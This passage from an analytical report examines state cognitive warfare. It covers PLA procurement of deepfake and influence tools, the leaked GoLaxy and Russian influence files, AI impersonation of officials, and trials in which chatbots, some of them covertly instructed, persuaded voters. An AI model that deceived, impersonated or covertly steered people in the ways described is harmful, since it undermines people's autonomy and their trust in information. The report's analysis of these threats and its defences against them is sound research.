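His remarks are evidence of the office's intentions but not its capabilities. Later commentary adds little independent confirmation. Giordano, for example, sees the initiative as a sign that the character of war is changing, but relies on the same newspaper report.

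Others in the American military community are moving the same way. The Information Professionals Association's *Offensive Cognitive Warfare* (2025) called the subject "an essential warfighting opportunity". Wasickanin, an Army public affairs officer, reports that in 2026 the Army graduated its first class from a revised psychological operations course that covers cognitive warfare. Congress seems less sure what the term means. A Senate committee asked the Pentagon for a definition and warned that people were confusing cognitive warfare with information warfare, cyberwarfare and influence operations, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

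### NATO's version

François du Cluzel, a French officer, strongly influenced NATO's work on cognitive warfare, which he defined as the use of technology to alter people's thinking, usually without their knowledge or consent. According to a 2025 review in Small Wars Journal, he first described it as an offensive form of cyber conflict, though he also called for countermeasures.

Recent research for NATO puts more emphasis on defence. Van Diggelen, Aidman and colleagues (2025), Dutch and Australian defence researchers writing for NATO's science organisation, begin with the example of a stabbing attack at a Sydney shopping centre in April 2024. For about 14 hours, social media users falsely named a student, Ben Cohen, as the killer. Antisemitic and pro-Kremlin accounts spread the claim, and a national television channel repeated it.

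They propose teams of people and AI that would detect such campaigns, remove accounts and messages, or expose the organisers in advance. They acknowledge that these measures immediately affect citizens who lose their posts or accounts and feel censored, while the attacker's damage appears slowly, as people lose trust in institutions.

The proposal is still untested, since it comes from a workshop, a literature review and this one scenario. In the scenario, removing the foreign accounts would not have stopped a television channel from making a mistake or local people from sincerely believing the rumour. The target was the public, so the proposal would do little for a minister whose own analysts had accepted a false report.

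Taiwan, which is not a NATO member but faces the PLA directly, has set up a research centre to counter Beijing's narratives.

### Whom may American forces deceive?

The deception manual forbids planners from targeting, misleading or trying to influence Congress, the American public or the American news media, even implicitly. Lawyers must check that each plan complies with American and international law, including the law of war, which prohibits tricks such as pretending to surrender in order to attack. Staff must also keep false information out of their own reports so that they don't deceive their own commander.

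Foreign publics have less protection, because the ban on misleading Congress, the public and the media covers only the American public and media. A separate policy bars military press officers from misinforming international media, but only where this would influence American decision-makers and public opinion. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say that psychological operations aimed at foreign audiences are generally truthful, in order to preserve credibility, although neither law nor policy requires it. An audience that catches a lie will not believe the next message. That reason for telling the truth is weaker when the audience doesn't know who is speaking, as with a network of fake accounts.

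NATO bases its model of cognitive warfare on legal and ethical frameworks, according to another article in Small Wars Journal (2026), which urges the Pentagon to do the same.

The rule protecting Americans is difficult to apply when they watch the same news as the enemy. In 1991 both Saddam and American voters watched CNN. On 27 February, the day before the fighting stopped, Schwarzkopf told reporters that he had wanted the Iraqis to expect a massive landing, and recalled how much the press had written about the rehearsals. The rehearsals were real, so nobody had to lie to the reporters, but their viewers got the same misleading impression as Saddam. Breitenbach recommended involving press officers in deception planning and limiting reporters' access through press pools. This might protect the deception, but it would also bring the press office closer to deception work, which it is supposed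 to stay out of. Fabricated video posted online would be even harder to keep from Americans.

### Who started it?

American officials usually describe their programmes as a response to rivals. Gray said the United States had to catch up with countries such as China and Iran "because we're behind from the technology perspective". According to the 2025 review in Small Wars Journal, the PLA introduced cognitive warfare.

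PLA authors such as Zeng and Shi point to American efforts to undermine Soviet beliefs, and the PLA took much of its idea of a cognitive domain from American sources. Russian authors have also looked to American examples, including the Strategic Defense Initiative and the term "perception management". From about 2010, influential Russian officers presented indirect methods, including information campaigns, as an answer to the West's military superiority.

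No single country invented the practice of manipulating enemy decision-makers, so any government can find a foreign precedent for what it wants to do. The review traces PLA writing on the cognitive domain to 2002, four years before the American manual that called the cognitive dimension the most important. But "neocortical warfare" was an American idea of the 1990s, Lefebvre's theory dates from the 1960s, and the Allies were deceiving German commanders in 1944. Chinese writers seem to have adopted the vocabulary from American writing, and Americans seem to have then used it to describe a Chinese threat.

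Calling a programme a response to a rival also makes it easier to fund and harder to criticise. The claim may still be sincere, since officers on each side do read the other's journals. But if every side responds to what the others publish, an ambitious article by one colonel can help to justify a real programme in another country.

### The offices that closed

While the Pentagon was developing ways to influence foreigners, the government closed or cut back several offices that watched for foreigners influencing Americans. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which exposed foreign propaganda, lost its authority in December 2024 because Congress did not renew it. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. In April Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the smaller office that had taken over the Global Engagement Center's work. In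 August Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced plans to wind down the Foreign Malign Influence Center and move its core work elsewhere in her office.

Rubio said the State Department's office had helped to censor Americans, and Bondi cited more pressing priorities and the risk of abuse. Their worry resembles the drawback that van Diggelen and colleagues acknowledge. The review in Small Wars Journal calls the closures misguided because Russia and China are expanding their efforts. It is hard to say how much protection the country lost, because an office that exposes a campaign rarely learns what the campaign would otherwise have achieved.

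These offices dealt mostly with campaigns aimed at the public. Under the Joint Chiefs' doctrine, the intelligence agencies are mainly responsible for detecting when an enemy is deceiving American commanders. Analysts study how the enemy has deceived before and look for behaviour that doesn't fit his usual pattern. A working group then asks what he might want the Americans to do, and looks for evidence that would confirm or rule out a plan to make them do it. The manual warns against dismissing small signs because they conflict with what everyone already assumes.

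If the group confirms a deception, the commander can ignore it, expose it, disrupt it, or pretend to believe it and then do something the enemy doesn't expect. Ignoring it may be best when any reaction would reveal how the Americans found out.

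## Have these doctrines shaped state spending on AI?

The PLA is paying for AI tools for influence operations, and some of its requests to companies use the vocabulary of cognitive domain operations. This does not prove that doctrine caused the purchases, because Chinese hospitals and courts, which have no military doctrine, buy similar software from the same industry. Much less is known about what Russia and the United States have bought.

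### What the PLA asked for

The best evidence is *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It examined more than 9,000 requests for proposals, or notices inviting companies to bid for work, that PLA units published between January 2023 and December 2024.

The researchers used keyword searches and a language model to pick these notices out of a larger set of procurement documents. They also used a language model to translate each notice into English and extract the project's details. They then read a large subset themselves and checked the translations against the Chinese originals. They defined "AI-related" broadly, including virtual reality, data management and robotics, so not all 9,000 notices are necessarily for AI systems.

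One PLA unit wanted an "intelligent deepfake system" that would collect video, audio, images and text from open sources, in at least ten languages, into a "fake sample library". Operators could search the library by keyword or by describing an object or action. They could also replace people's faces or heads in a video with samples from the library, and generate new scenes with pictures and voices. In a crisis, they could make a forgery without first having to gather material.

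Another request was for software to detect deepfakes, including swapped faces and heads. The supplier had to provide four detection models and three sets of test data. Defenders need such software, but a forger could also use it to check a fake before releasing it.

Another request was for a system based on a large language model that would gather "cognitive domain information" from across the internet and analyse targets in depth. Probasco and colleagues think it was meant to study people's online traces to influence them, though it could also measure how a population reacts to events. A separate request was for a simulator showing how information spreads through online networks, how public opinion shifts and how an influence campaign unfolds. It would use data on who communicates with whom and how online communities are organised.

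The request closest to manipulating individuals was for a platform on which many software agents would simulate social engineering, or tricking people into revealing secrets or compromising security. Another request, for portable deepfake systems for use in Tibet, was not aimed at foreigners.

Most budgets were fairly small, and many schedules ran only three to six months. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign that the PLA was experimenting and did not expect every project to succeed. The notices also seem intended to attract firms from outside the traditional defence industry, although many excluded companies less than three years old.

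The researchers state two limits. Their data include only public documents, and they did not count requests by technique or military task, because many notices were too vague or covered several tasks. Without those counts, the study is compatible with influence making up 1 per cent of the 9,000 requests or 10 per cent. Readers therefore cannot tell how large a share the researchers mean when they cite a "preponderance" of requests for deepfake and targeting tools as a sign of the PLA's intentions.

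Probasco and colleagues also don't know whether any of the requests led to a working system. Outsiders cannot easily check the quotations, because the notices are no longer online and the researchers withheld the references, though they invite readers to ask about sources.

The PLA's interest has continued since 2024. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, a PLA unit asked in August 2025 for a system built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, mainly to translate, summarise and write documents. The same analysis lists cognitive domain operations among the many tasks the PLA is trying language models on.

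### A researcher and his future customers

It is rarely clear from procurement notices where an idea came from, but the career of Li Bicheng, which RAND traced in a 2024 study, gives some indication. Li moved from the PLA's Information Engineering University to the civilian Huaqiao University. In 2019 he and co-authors from Base 311, the PLA's influence operations unit, published a design for software agents that would steer online opinion. The agents would find a topic, write posts to suit each account and choose when to release them.

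Li is an engineer, and his co-authors belonged to a unit that could have used the system he designed. Their collaboration makes it hard to tell whether the doctrine or the technology came first, and it doesn't show that Base 311 bought or built the system.

### What the GoLaxy documents show

GoLaxy, a Beijing company that grew out of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences, is better documented. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* reports that Brett Goldstein, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, received a link to 399 leaked pages in April 2025. His colleague Brett Benson, who reads Mandarin, was sceptical at first. The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) reported that an employee unhappy with pay and conditions had apparently leaked the documents, and that most of the dated ones were from 2020, 2022 and 2023.

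The company's main influence product was called GoPro. In a pitch written around 2020 for leaders of the academy, GoLaxy's team described a system that tracks political events, finds the people driving a debate, helps write posts and distributes them through hundreds of humanlike bot accounts. The team said it had identified about 3,000 key participants and 100 opinion leaders among 180,000 Twitter users in Hong Kong. GoLaxy told The New York Times that it had not created a bot network or done any work related to Hong Kong. After the newspaper contacted it, the company removed references to its national security work from its website.

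The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) reports that the Taiwanese research group Doublethink Lab found PLA Unit 61716, also known as Base 311, on a client list in the documents. The list also includes the Central Military Commission's science and technology commission and the Taiwan Affairs Office. The Base 311 entry is the closest known link between the unit that would carry out the doctrine and a company that sells the tools. But the company wrote the list, which does not show what Base 311 bought or whether it used the purchases.

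Reports differ on how many American politicians GoLaxy had profiled. The New York Times reported "117 current and former members of Congress" and noted that all the representatives listed were Republicans, while Defense One (2025) wrote of 117 sitting lawmakers. Doublethink Lab found a dashboard with data on all members of the 117th Congress, which sat from 2021 to 2023 and had more than 500 members. The repeated 117 suggests that somebody mistook the number of the Congress for a head count, but there may have been two different lists.

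The depth of the profiles matters more than their number, but the documents do not show how detailed the American data are. For Taiwan, the Taipei Times (2026) reports that the database holds 170 detailed files on politicians, listing their party, jobs, birthplace, residence, education and religion, with a short biography. A separate project was meant to sort people named in at least 50,000 news articles into hardline, friendly, swing and neutral figures. Each group was to have at least 1,000 people, whom the company could then connect with divisive campaigns.

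In March 2024 GoLaxy's staff listed 19 components that a monitoring system should record about a politician, including career, family tree, social connections, linked accounts, favourite topics and the hours at which the person posts. The basic facts were to come from Wikidata, a free public database. No component covers which reports a politician believes or how he decides under pressure. Such a profile would help somebody write an attack on a minister or choose a topic that annoys him, but it falls far short of the knowledge of a commander's filter that reflexive control requires.

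The GoLaxy files are therefore good evidence of an attempt to influence public debate, with politicians as its subjects, but little evidence of an attempt to steer those politicians' own decisions. They are also more reliable evidence of ambitions than of results. Doublethink Lab confidently attributed only four social media accounts to the company, and former officials told The New York Times that American agencies had seen no evidence of GoLaxy influence operations in the United States.

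### Russia and the United States

The best recent evidence on Russia concerns the Social Design Agency, a public relations firm. *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal 'Cognitive Strikes' on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026) describes several dozen leaked files, including screenshots of chats between the firm's staff and officials of the Russian presidential administration. One senior official, whom the reporters identify as Sofia Zakharova, appears to oversee funding and waits for approval from someone more senior.

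A planning document from May 2023 proposes "cognitive strikes" on Western audiences to deepen divisions among elites and stir up protests. Plans for 2026 include an AI-driven knowledge base about Germany that already held more than 200,000 pages, a database to monitor nearly 10,000 opinion leaders, and a tracker for 100 prominent French opposition figures. Another project, an anonymous website in the style of a think tank, seems aimed at Western think tanks. The site might reach ministers through the people who advise them.

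The vocabulary comes from cognitive warfare, but the methods are mostly propaganda and provocation. Reports on completed operations present press coverage and millions of views as successes. One more devious plan required the people hired to vandalise a monument to Charles de Gaulle in Paris to believe they were working for Ukraine, so that they would mislead the police if arrested. But false-flag recruitment is an old trick and does not require Lefebvre's theory.

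The reporters give no budget figures. The firm also worked for the president's office, while reflexive control developed mainly among military officers, so the files reveal little about what the armed forces buy. The files show that the Russian state spends money on influence and is adding AI to that work, but they do not show that reflexive control is the reason.

The American record is thin in another way. Sam Gray described a Pentagon plan in 2026, not a purchase. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has funded studies of influence for longer, including a 2011 programme on how stories affect the brain and another on social media in strategic communication, but these were not purchases of working tools. A comparison with China would need a survey of American contracts like the one CSET made of Chinese notices.

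### Four explanations

A link between doctrine and spending on AI could have several explanations, each of which leads to different predictions. Doctrine may drive purchases, or officers may write doctrine around whatever companies can already sell. Researchers may write doctrine to win funds, or fear of a rival's programme may drive both the writing and the buying.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
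|---|---|---|
| Doctrine drives purchases | Units with an influence mission buy first and ask for things nobody yet sells | Organisations with no such doctrine buy the same tools just as eagerly |
| Technology drives doctrine | Articles about a method appear soon after a product makes it possible | Officers ask for a tool years before it exists |
| Researchers write to win funds | Authors or their institutes receive the contracts they argued for | Commanders with nothing to gain ask for the tools unprompted |
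| Fear of a rival drives both | Spending rises after news of a rival's programme and falls if the programme ends | Spending stays the same whatever the rival does |

The history of the Chinese industry favours technology as the explanation for state spending. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) traces the industry to the Communist Party's fear of public opinion at home. By 2009 GoLaxy was selling a system for monitoring public opinion, which it advertised using the example of the 2008 contaminated milk powder scandal. In 2016 a central government directive made officials at every level responsible for responding quickly to online outcries, and universities, courts, hospitals and tax offices became regular customers. Some local authorities in small cities now want to control thousands of fake accounts.

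The basic product therefore existed years before "cognitive domain operations" became the PLA's main term for online influence. Firms could relabel software for calming angry patients as a weapon for the cognitive domain. Ohlberg observes that companies adopt the Party's language to align themselves with its global priorities.

This explanation fits forged video and audio less well. PLA researchers were proposing such forgeries by 2005, long before the notices of 2023 and 2024, so in this case the idea came before the tool. But the wish to forge an enemy's orders is so old that it may not come from modern doctrine at all.

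There is some direct evidence that doctrine drives purchases, since a request for "cognitive domain information" uses the PLA's own terms. But if doctrine drives purchases, some requests should also be for tools that only the doctrine calls for. The most distinctive Chinese idea is cognitive modelling of particular leaders, and none of the requests that Probasco and colleagues describe is clearly for such a model. The tools they found mostly suit mass persuasion. The PLA may buy models of leaders secretly. Military and intelligence units usually don't publish the details of their purchases, as Ohlberg points out, so the public notices probably miss the most sensitive ones.

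GoLaxy's files are the best evidence of researchers seeking money. The team behind GoPro told the academy's leaders that more than 50 people had developed the system without state projects or funding, and asked for more resources. A development plan for 2021 left identifying the system's core users until 2022 and 2023, and aimed for national projects and prizes after that. In another planning document, the staff complained that they lacked special data and real uses for their analysis, and proposed attaching themselves to a "base" and a "bureau" that would have both. A 2020 sales plan gave the security team a target of 42 million yuan and assigned more than half of it to three salespeople the company had not yet hired.

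GoLaxy appears to have been a supplier looking for a customer. It was also not very rich. The Wire China's *GoLaxy in the News* (2025) gives a valuation of $44.2 million in August 2022, and Ohlberg notes that the documents mention limited funding and trouble creating fake personas on Facebook. But GoLaxy's staff were writing pitches and project proposals that borrowed the doctrine's language, and there is no sign that they wrote the doctrine itself. Showing that researchers invent doctrine for money would require cases such as Li's in which the author of an influential article later won the contract for it.

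Fear of the United States appears throughout this material. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* reviewed 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and found that many defence experts worried that the PLA was behind the American military in AI. One project text in the GoLaxy files proposes a set of "intelligent" weapons for opinion warfare and justifies them by listing American projects and military publications. It also cites the outdated American idea of "neocortical warfare".

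Two of the four DARPA projects on the list of American projects are odd choices, because GoLaxy itself described them as defensive. One was a competition to identify bots on Twitter, and the other was meant to resist phishing and social engineering. A reader who feared the United States might sincerely see both as preparation for an attack, since anyone who can detect bots knows how to hide them. An applicant who wanted money would have included them because they could be seen that way.

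Funding proposals are therefore weak evidence of fear. Better evidence would come from officials who had nothing to gain from the funding, for example in the minutes of a budget meeting. A rival's withdrawal would also be informative. If Washington cancelled its cognitive warfare programme and Chinese spending did not change, fear of that programme could not have been the main cause of that spending.

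The explanations are compatible, and the most likely account for China combines them. Domestic censorship created the firms and their software. Doctrine gave military units a reason to want the software and a name for it, and sellers cited the American threat when asking for more money. Doctrine probably influenced what the PLA wanted to do with the tools abroad more than whether the tools existed. For Russia and the United States, too little is public to choose among the explanations.

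CSET could test this for China fairly easily by comparing the units that issued the notices with the units whose officers had written about cognitive domain operations. If 20 of 40 units that had published on the subject asked for influence tools, against 10 of 200 other units, the rates of 50 and 5 per cent would suggest a connection. But a unit that bought the software first and then wrote about it would produce the same figures, so CSET would also need to check the dates of the articles and notices. Even if the articles came first, one commander's enthusiasm might explain both.

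## What can AI now do to a leader's judgement?

A state can use AI to contact a foreign leader under a false identity, try to change the leader's mind in conversation, or apply pressure through the public. Impersonators have already reached foreign ministers and apparently a prime minister, though most seem to have wanted passwords or money. In trials, chatbots have changed the opinions of tens of thousands of volunteers, but none of the volunteers was a national leader.

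### The fake Rubio

In mid-June 2025 an impostor opened an account on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, with the display name marco.rubio@state.gov, and used AI to pose as Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state. According to CBS News' *“Unknown actor” using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*, the impostor contacted at least three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress, leaving voicemails for at least two of them and sending one a text invitation to talk on Signal. The State Department thought the impostor probably wanted "access to information or accounts".

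It is unclear whether anyone believed the fake Rubio messages. *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio* (Lee, 2025) quotes an anonymous official who called the hoaxes unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated". eWeek's *Marco Rubio AI Messaging Scam Targets Global Leaders* reports that some recipients at first thought they were genuine. The two accounts may both be right, since a recipient could believe a message at first and still disclose nothing.

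That spring, elected officials and business executives had received calls and texts from someone posing as Susie Wiles, President Trump's chief of staff. The caller seemed to have the contacts from Wiles's phone, and some people heard a voice like hers. Raw Story's *New Susie Wiles imposter reaches world leader* (August 2026), citing a Politico report, described messages between another false Wiles and Andy Burnham, the new British prime minister. If the report is accurate, an impostor exchanged messages with a head of government more than a year after newspapers had covered the same trick. Messages like these don't necessarily require AI.

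In most of the cases with a known motive, the attackers wanted access or money:

- **Mexico.** Police arrested a former treasurer of the state of Michoacán on suspicion of extorting money from judges, governors and employees of the presidency with cloned voices, according to Jamaica Observer's *Mexico busts extortion network that used AI to clone VIP voices* (2026).
- **China.** Hackers posed as a former US official and proposed joint work on AI to fewer than ten people, then sent them to websites that stole their passwords, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Chinese Hackers Impersonated Ex-US Official to Steal Emails From AI Experts* (2026).
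- **Russia.** The FBI warned that Russian intelligence officers were trying to steal the backup keys to prominent people's Signal accounts, as Muncaster (2026) reported in *FBI Sounds Alarm Over Russian Intelligence Signal Phishing*.

None of these attackers is known to have wanted a particular political decision. But stolen correspondence could later help an attacker influence a leader's decisions, because it shows which people and reports the leader trusts.

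The case closest to complete success involved an ordinary victim. *Southeast Asia's scammers' new disguise?* (Beltran, 2026) describes how a fake prime minister of Singapore joined a Zoom call and helped scammers take US$3.8 million from a man. The scammers wanted one particular decision, their false information reached the person who could make it, and he would hardly have paid without it. The evidence for this case is better than for most of the famous examples of reflexive control.

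A foreign minister is harder to fool because she may know Rubio personally and her staff can ring his office, but this protection works only if she uses it. In March 2025, senior American officials discussed plans to strike Yemen in a Signal group and accidentally included a journalist. Leaders who communicate through messaging apps like this bypass the staff who would otherwise check who is contacting them.

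### What chatbots did to volunteers

A chatbot can also persuade people by argument, without impersonating someone in authority. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of trials, in which 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the model argued for a position. On average, their final ratings were about 9.4 points closer to the model's position than those of people who had no such conversation. Talking to a model was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message that a model had written.

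The models persuaded mainly by supplying information. Of the eight strategies the researchers tested, telling the model to use facts and evidence worked best, and telling it to appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than simply telling it to be persuasive. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move people by 15.9 points, but about 30 per cent of the claims in such conversations were inaccurate.

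A state would not need the best model. The researchers had a small, freely available model write several replies, and trained a second model to predict which would be most persuasive. Using the replies it chose raised the small model's effect from about 6 to 9 points, roughly the same as a much larger commercial model's.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues themselves and did about eight hours of paid research, but the AI still moved listeners 4.6 points further. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them did not close the gap. The AI normally replied with about 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited it to about 55 words and made it wait a minute and a half before replying, it did no better than the coached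 debaters.

A manipulator usually needs the target to act, and a change of opinion may not lead to action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), a short conversation with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 points in another. The 14,779 participants were British adults. The methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathised with the cause. This resembles Magruder's principle in the American deception manual, since it suggests that strengthening an existing inclination may be easier than reversing it.

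Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans chat with a model that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024, and most of the resulting change in opinion faded. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) summarises the trial.

| Trial | Effect straight after the conversation | Effect later |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, on presidential candidates | 2 to 3 points out of 100 | About a third left after one month |
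| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, on policy issues | 9.4 points on average | 36 to 42 per cent left after one month, for one model |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, on policy issues | 12.9 points among people who took the follow-up | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |

A change of opinion that fades can still be useful to a manipulator who can choose when to act. The dates of summits and parliamentary votes are public, so a change that lasts a week may be enough.

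### Does it help to know the target?

Chinese military authors hope to tailor messages to individuals, and Russian theorists want to know the enemy commander's filter. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested a mild version of such personalisation. They gave some models the participant's initial opinion and a written explanation of it, and trained others on nine further details such as age and party. Personalisation increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average and never by more than one point.

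This weakens the case for steering leaders with profiles like GoLaxy's, which consist largely of such details. The participant's own explanation is also a small sample of how that person reasons, so the trial came closer to testing a filter than a trial using only demographic details would have. But an intelligence service could collect much more than a paragraph about a president, and a chatbot without a profile can still learn about its listener during the conversation. The result shows that a little personal information adds little, but not whether thirty years of speeches and stolen emails would add more.

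### Eight weeks of hints

Participants in most of these trials were paid to discuss politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary life by giving 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. After four weeks, they instructed some of the chatbots to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group kept the ordinary chatbot and, at the end, had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued with them.

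The hints moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary), while the single open argument moved them by 0.36. In a vote among the participants on a payment of $1,500 a month, the open argument would have shifted the result by 21 percentage points and the hints by 1, too little to distinguish from chance.

The chatbot rarely gave hints. It raised the subject in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten participants never encountered it, even though the researchers had added features that nudged people towards economic topics. The hints also seemed to have little effect. Participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings received more than twice as many hints as those with the fewest, but their views changed no more.

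A minister might give a manipulator more openings than a voter does, because she works all day on the subject he cares about. But she would have to be using a chatbot that he controls or has corrupted, which makes this a problem of software security as much as persuasion.

### Pressure through the public

A government can target a minister's voters instead of the minister. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside China's Cognitive Warfare Playbook Against Taiwan* reports that in April 2026 Taiwan's National Security Bureau detected 13,000 suspicious accounts and 860,000 disputed messages, including AI-generated content about defence, foreign affairs and the economy. After Trump met Xi Jinping in May, the bureau found nearly 100 accounts and more than 9,000 messages about the summit. That is an average of about 66 messages per account in April and 90 about the summit. These figures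 measure effort but do not show how many people read the messages.

In May 2024 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, rated the reach of five covert influence operations that had used its models, on a scale from one to six. None scored above two, meaning that they had posted on several platforms without spreading into genuine communities. Models have improved a lot since then, but a better model does not by itself bring an account more readers.

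The best evidence of an effect in Taiwan is a telephone survey by Doublethink Lab. It found that supporters of the two main opposition parties, and people who got their news from influencers and fan pages, were more likely to agree with rumours linked to China. But people who already distrust the government may choose those sources, so the survey cannot show that the rumours changed anyone's mind. The institute concedes this, and notes that Doublethink Lab has ties to the governing party.

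A foreign campaign is also hard to separate from the domestic argument it exploits. In December 2021 a rumour spread that the United States was hollowing out Taiwan's leading chipmaker and would then abandon the island. The rumour began in Taiwan, and media linked to the Chinese Communist Party exaggerated it. A president who worried about it would have been responding partly to her own voters.

Fake accounts might affect a leader without persuading any voters. If Arvenia's ministry judges public feeling by counting posts, Belmar can make residents of the northern ports look angry when they aren't. The minister would then hold the squadron back for fear of public anger. This would be ordinary military deception with accounts in place of dummy boats, and cheap AI text suits it well because the posts need only be numerous and varied. Counting accounts, as Taiwan does, is a reasonable defence.

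China has also pressured individual officers. In October 2025, police in Xiamen offered rewards for information about 18 Taiwanese officers whom they accused of psychological warfare, and published their names, photographs and identity card numbers. This is coercion rather than deception and doesn't require AI, but AI would make it easier to compile such files on thousands of people.

### From volunteers to ministers

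No published trial appears to have tested a persuasive chatbot on serving officials or military officers. The closest evidence comes from other political experiments. Joshua Kertzer's *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022) compared 162 treatments that researchers had given to both elites and ordinary citizens, and concluded that scholars overstate how differently the two groups decide. So there is no good reason to assume that leaders are immune to persuasion, though some of their circumstances make them harder to persuade.

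Leaders tend to have firm views on the subjects they deal with. In the trials by Lin and colleagues, chatbots moved support for presidential candidates by only 2 to 3 points, but moved opinion on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs by more than 10. A minister's view of a rival she has faced for a decade is probably hard to change, like a voter's view of Trump. On a narrow technical question, such as whether a new landing craft can cross the strait in winter, she may have no view and be much easier to persuade. In the contest with the debaters, AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among better-informed listeners, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0 among less-informed ones.

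Staff are probably a better protection than firm views. AI seems to persuade by delivering a large volume of claims, and an aide who condenses a conversation to half a page removes most of them. If 30 per cent of the claims are inaccurate, as in the most persuasive conversations, an aide who checks three at random has about a two in three chance of finding at least one inaccurate claim (1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66). Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that participants had little success at this on their own, with almost no relation between how many of a persuader's claims were inaccurate and how strongly listeners felt that it had lied.

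The aides are therefore more likely targets than the minister. They read long documents and exchange messages with scholars they have never met. The Chinese hackers approached AI experts, and a 2025 campaign, which investigators linked to Russian foreign intelligence, approached think-tank researchers and former State Department officials. Both campaigns sought access to accounts, but they show that spies already target people close to those in power.

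A leader who must decide quickly, such as a minister with one evening, is easier to sway because an argument has no time to wear off. An exploratory analysis by Velez and colleagues found that the hidden hints had about three times their average effect on people who had an opening for such a hint in the last day before the final survey. The researchers warn against reading this as cause and effect, but it fits how quickly effects faded in the other trials.

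Shared decisions can protect a government, since colleagues may notice a weak argument, but a close vote leaves it vulnerable. Suppose a council of nine is split five to four against a ceasefire, and a manipulator argues with each of the five. If each has an independent 10 per cent chance of changing sides, the chance that at least one does, enough to reverse the vote, is about 41 per cent (1 − 0.9⁵). The manipulator would have to reach all five without any of them discussing the arguments with each other.

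### Do cheap fakes mainly breed distrust?

Many people argue that fakes seldom convince anyone of a particular lie and mainly make people doubt everything. A politician embarrassed by a genuine recording can then dismiss it as fake, an advantage often called the "liar's dividend".

If most urgent voice messages from unfamiliar numbers are clones, a minister could stop trusting all of them. This would protect her from impostors, but it would also prevent allies from warning her that way. Similarly, a defender learns nothing from seeing an attacker's preparations if half of them are faked. A manipulator who only wanted to make such messages useless to the minister, which is a destructive kind of reflexive control, could do so with a large number of mediocre fakes.

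Some evidence suggests that suspicion weakens AI persuasion. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found that a short warning beforehand made people harder for a chatbot to persuade. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, found in a trial with 2,144 Americans that a chatbot persuaded people less when they believed it was biased against their side. Even the restrained hints in the eight-week trial made users rate the chatbot as more biased and feel less inclined to keep using it.

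But people can suspect one source without becoming distrustful in general, and users in the eight-week trial still trusted the chatbot about as much as the control group did. Many people also go on believing fakes. The man on the Zoom call paid, and Burnham apparently engaged with someone impersonating Wiles after a year of warnings. According to Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, researchers have not found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive. In the Taiwanese survey, opposition supporters tended to agree with rumours about the governing party, while its own supporters did not, which looks more like choosing what to believe than doubting everything.

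The argument about distrust probably applies better to governments than to the public, because governments respond to fakes by changing their procedures. After the Rubio hoax, the State Department warned every embassy. A ministry can require its staff to confirm each unexpected message by calling a number they already have, which would have stopped most of the impersonations described above. Confirming takes a few minutes, a delay that matters little on most days but could be serious if the message is about an attack already under way.

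## Can the machines that advise leaders be manipulated?

Colonel Leonenko, who described the filter a commander uses to sort true reports from false ones, argued in 1995 that computers would make reflexive control harder in one way and easier in another. A computer handles data quickly and accurately, so a staff that uses one can more easily detect a trick. But a computer has no intuition, so it may accept a picture that would make an experienced officer uneasy.

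Suppose Belmar fills its northern harbours with decoy landing craft, and Arvenia runs a program on satellite photographs of them. If the program compares the craft with fuel deliveries, it may find within seconds that none of them has ever refuelled. If it only counts hulls, it will report a fleet, even though an experienced sailor might notice that the boats sit too high in the water.

Leonenko was thinking mainly of reconnaissance equipment and weapon guidance, which he called "impassive in assessing what is occurring". Thomas distinguishes between manipulating the sensors that collect information and manipulating the minds or software that interpret it. His example is the Yugoslav decoys in Kosovo, which fooled NATO's sensors and drew its fire. He gives the episode one sentence, with no count of decoys or wasted bombs. The episode also doesn't test Leonenko's point about intuition, because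 people, who have intuition, were still choosing the targets.

### What the machines take in

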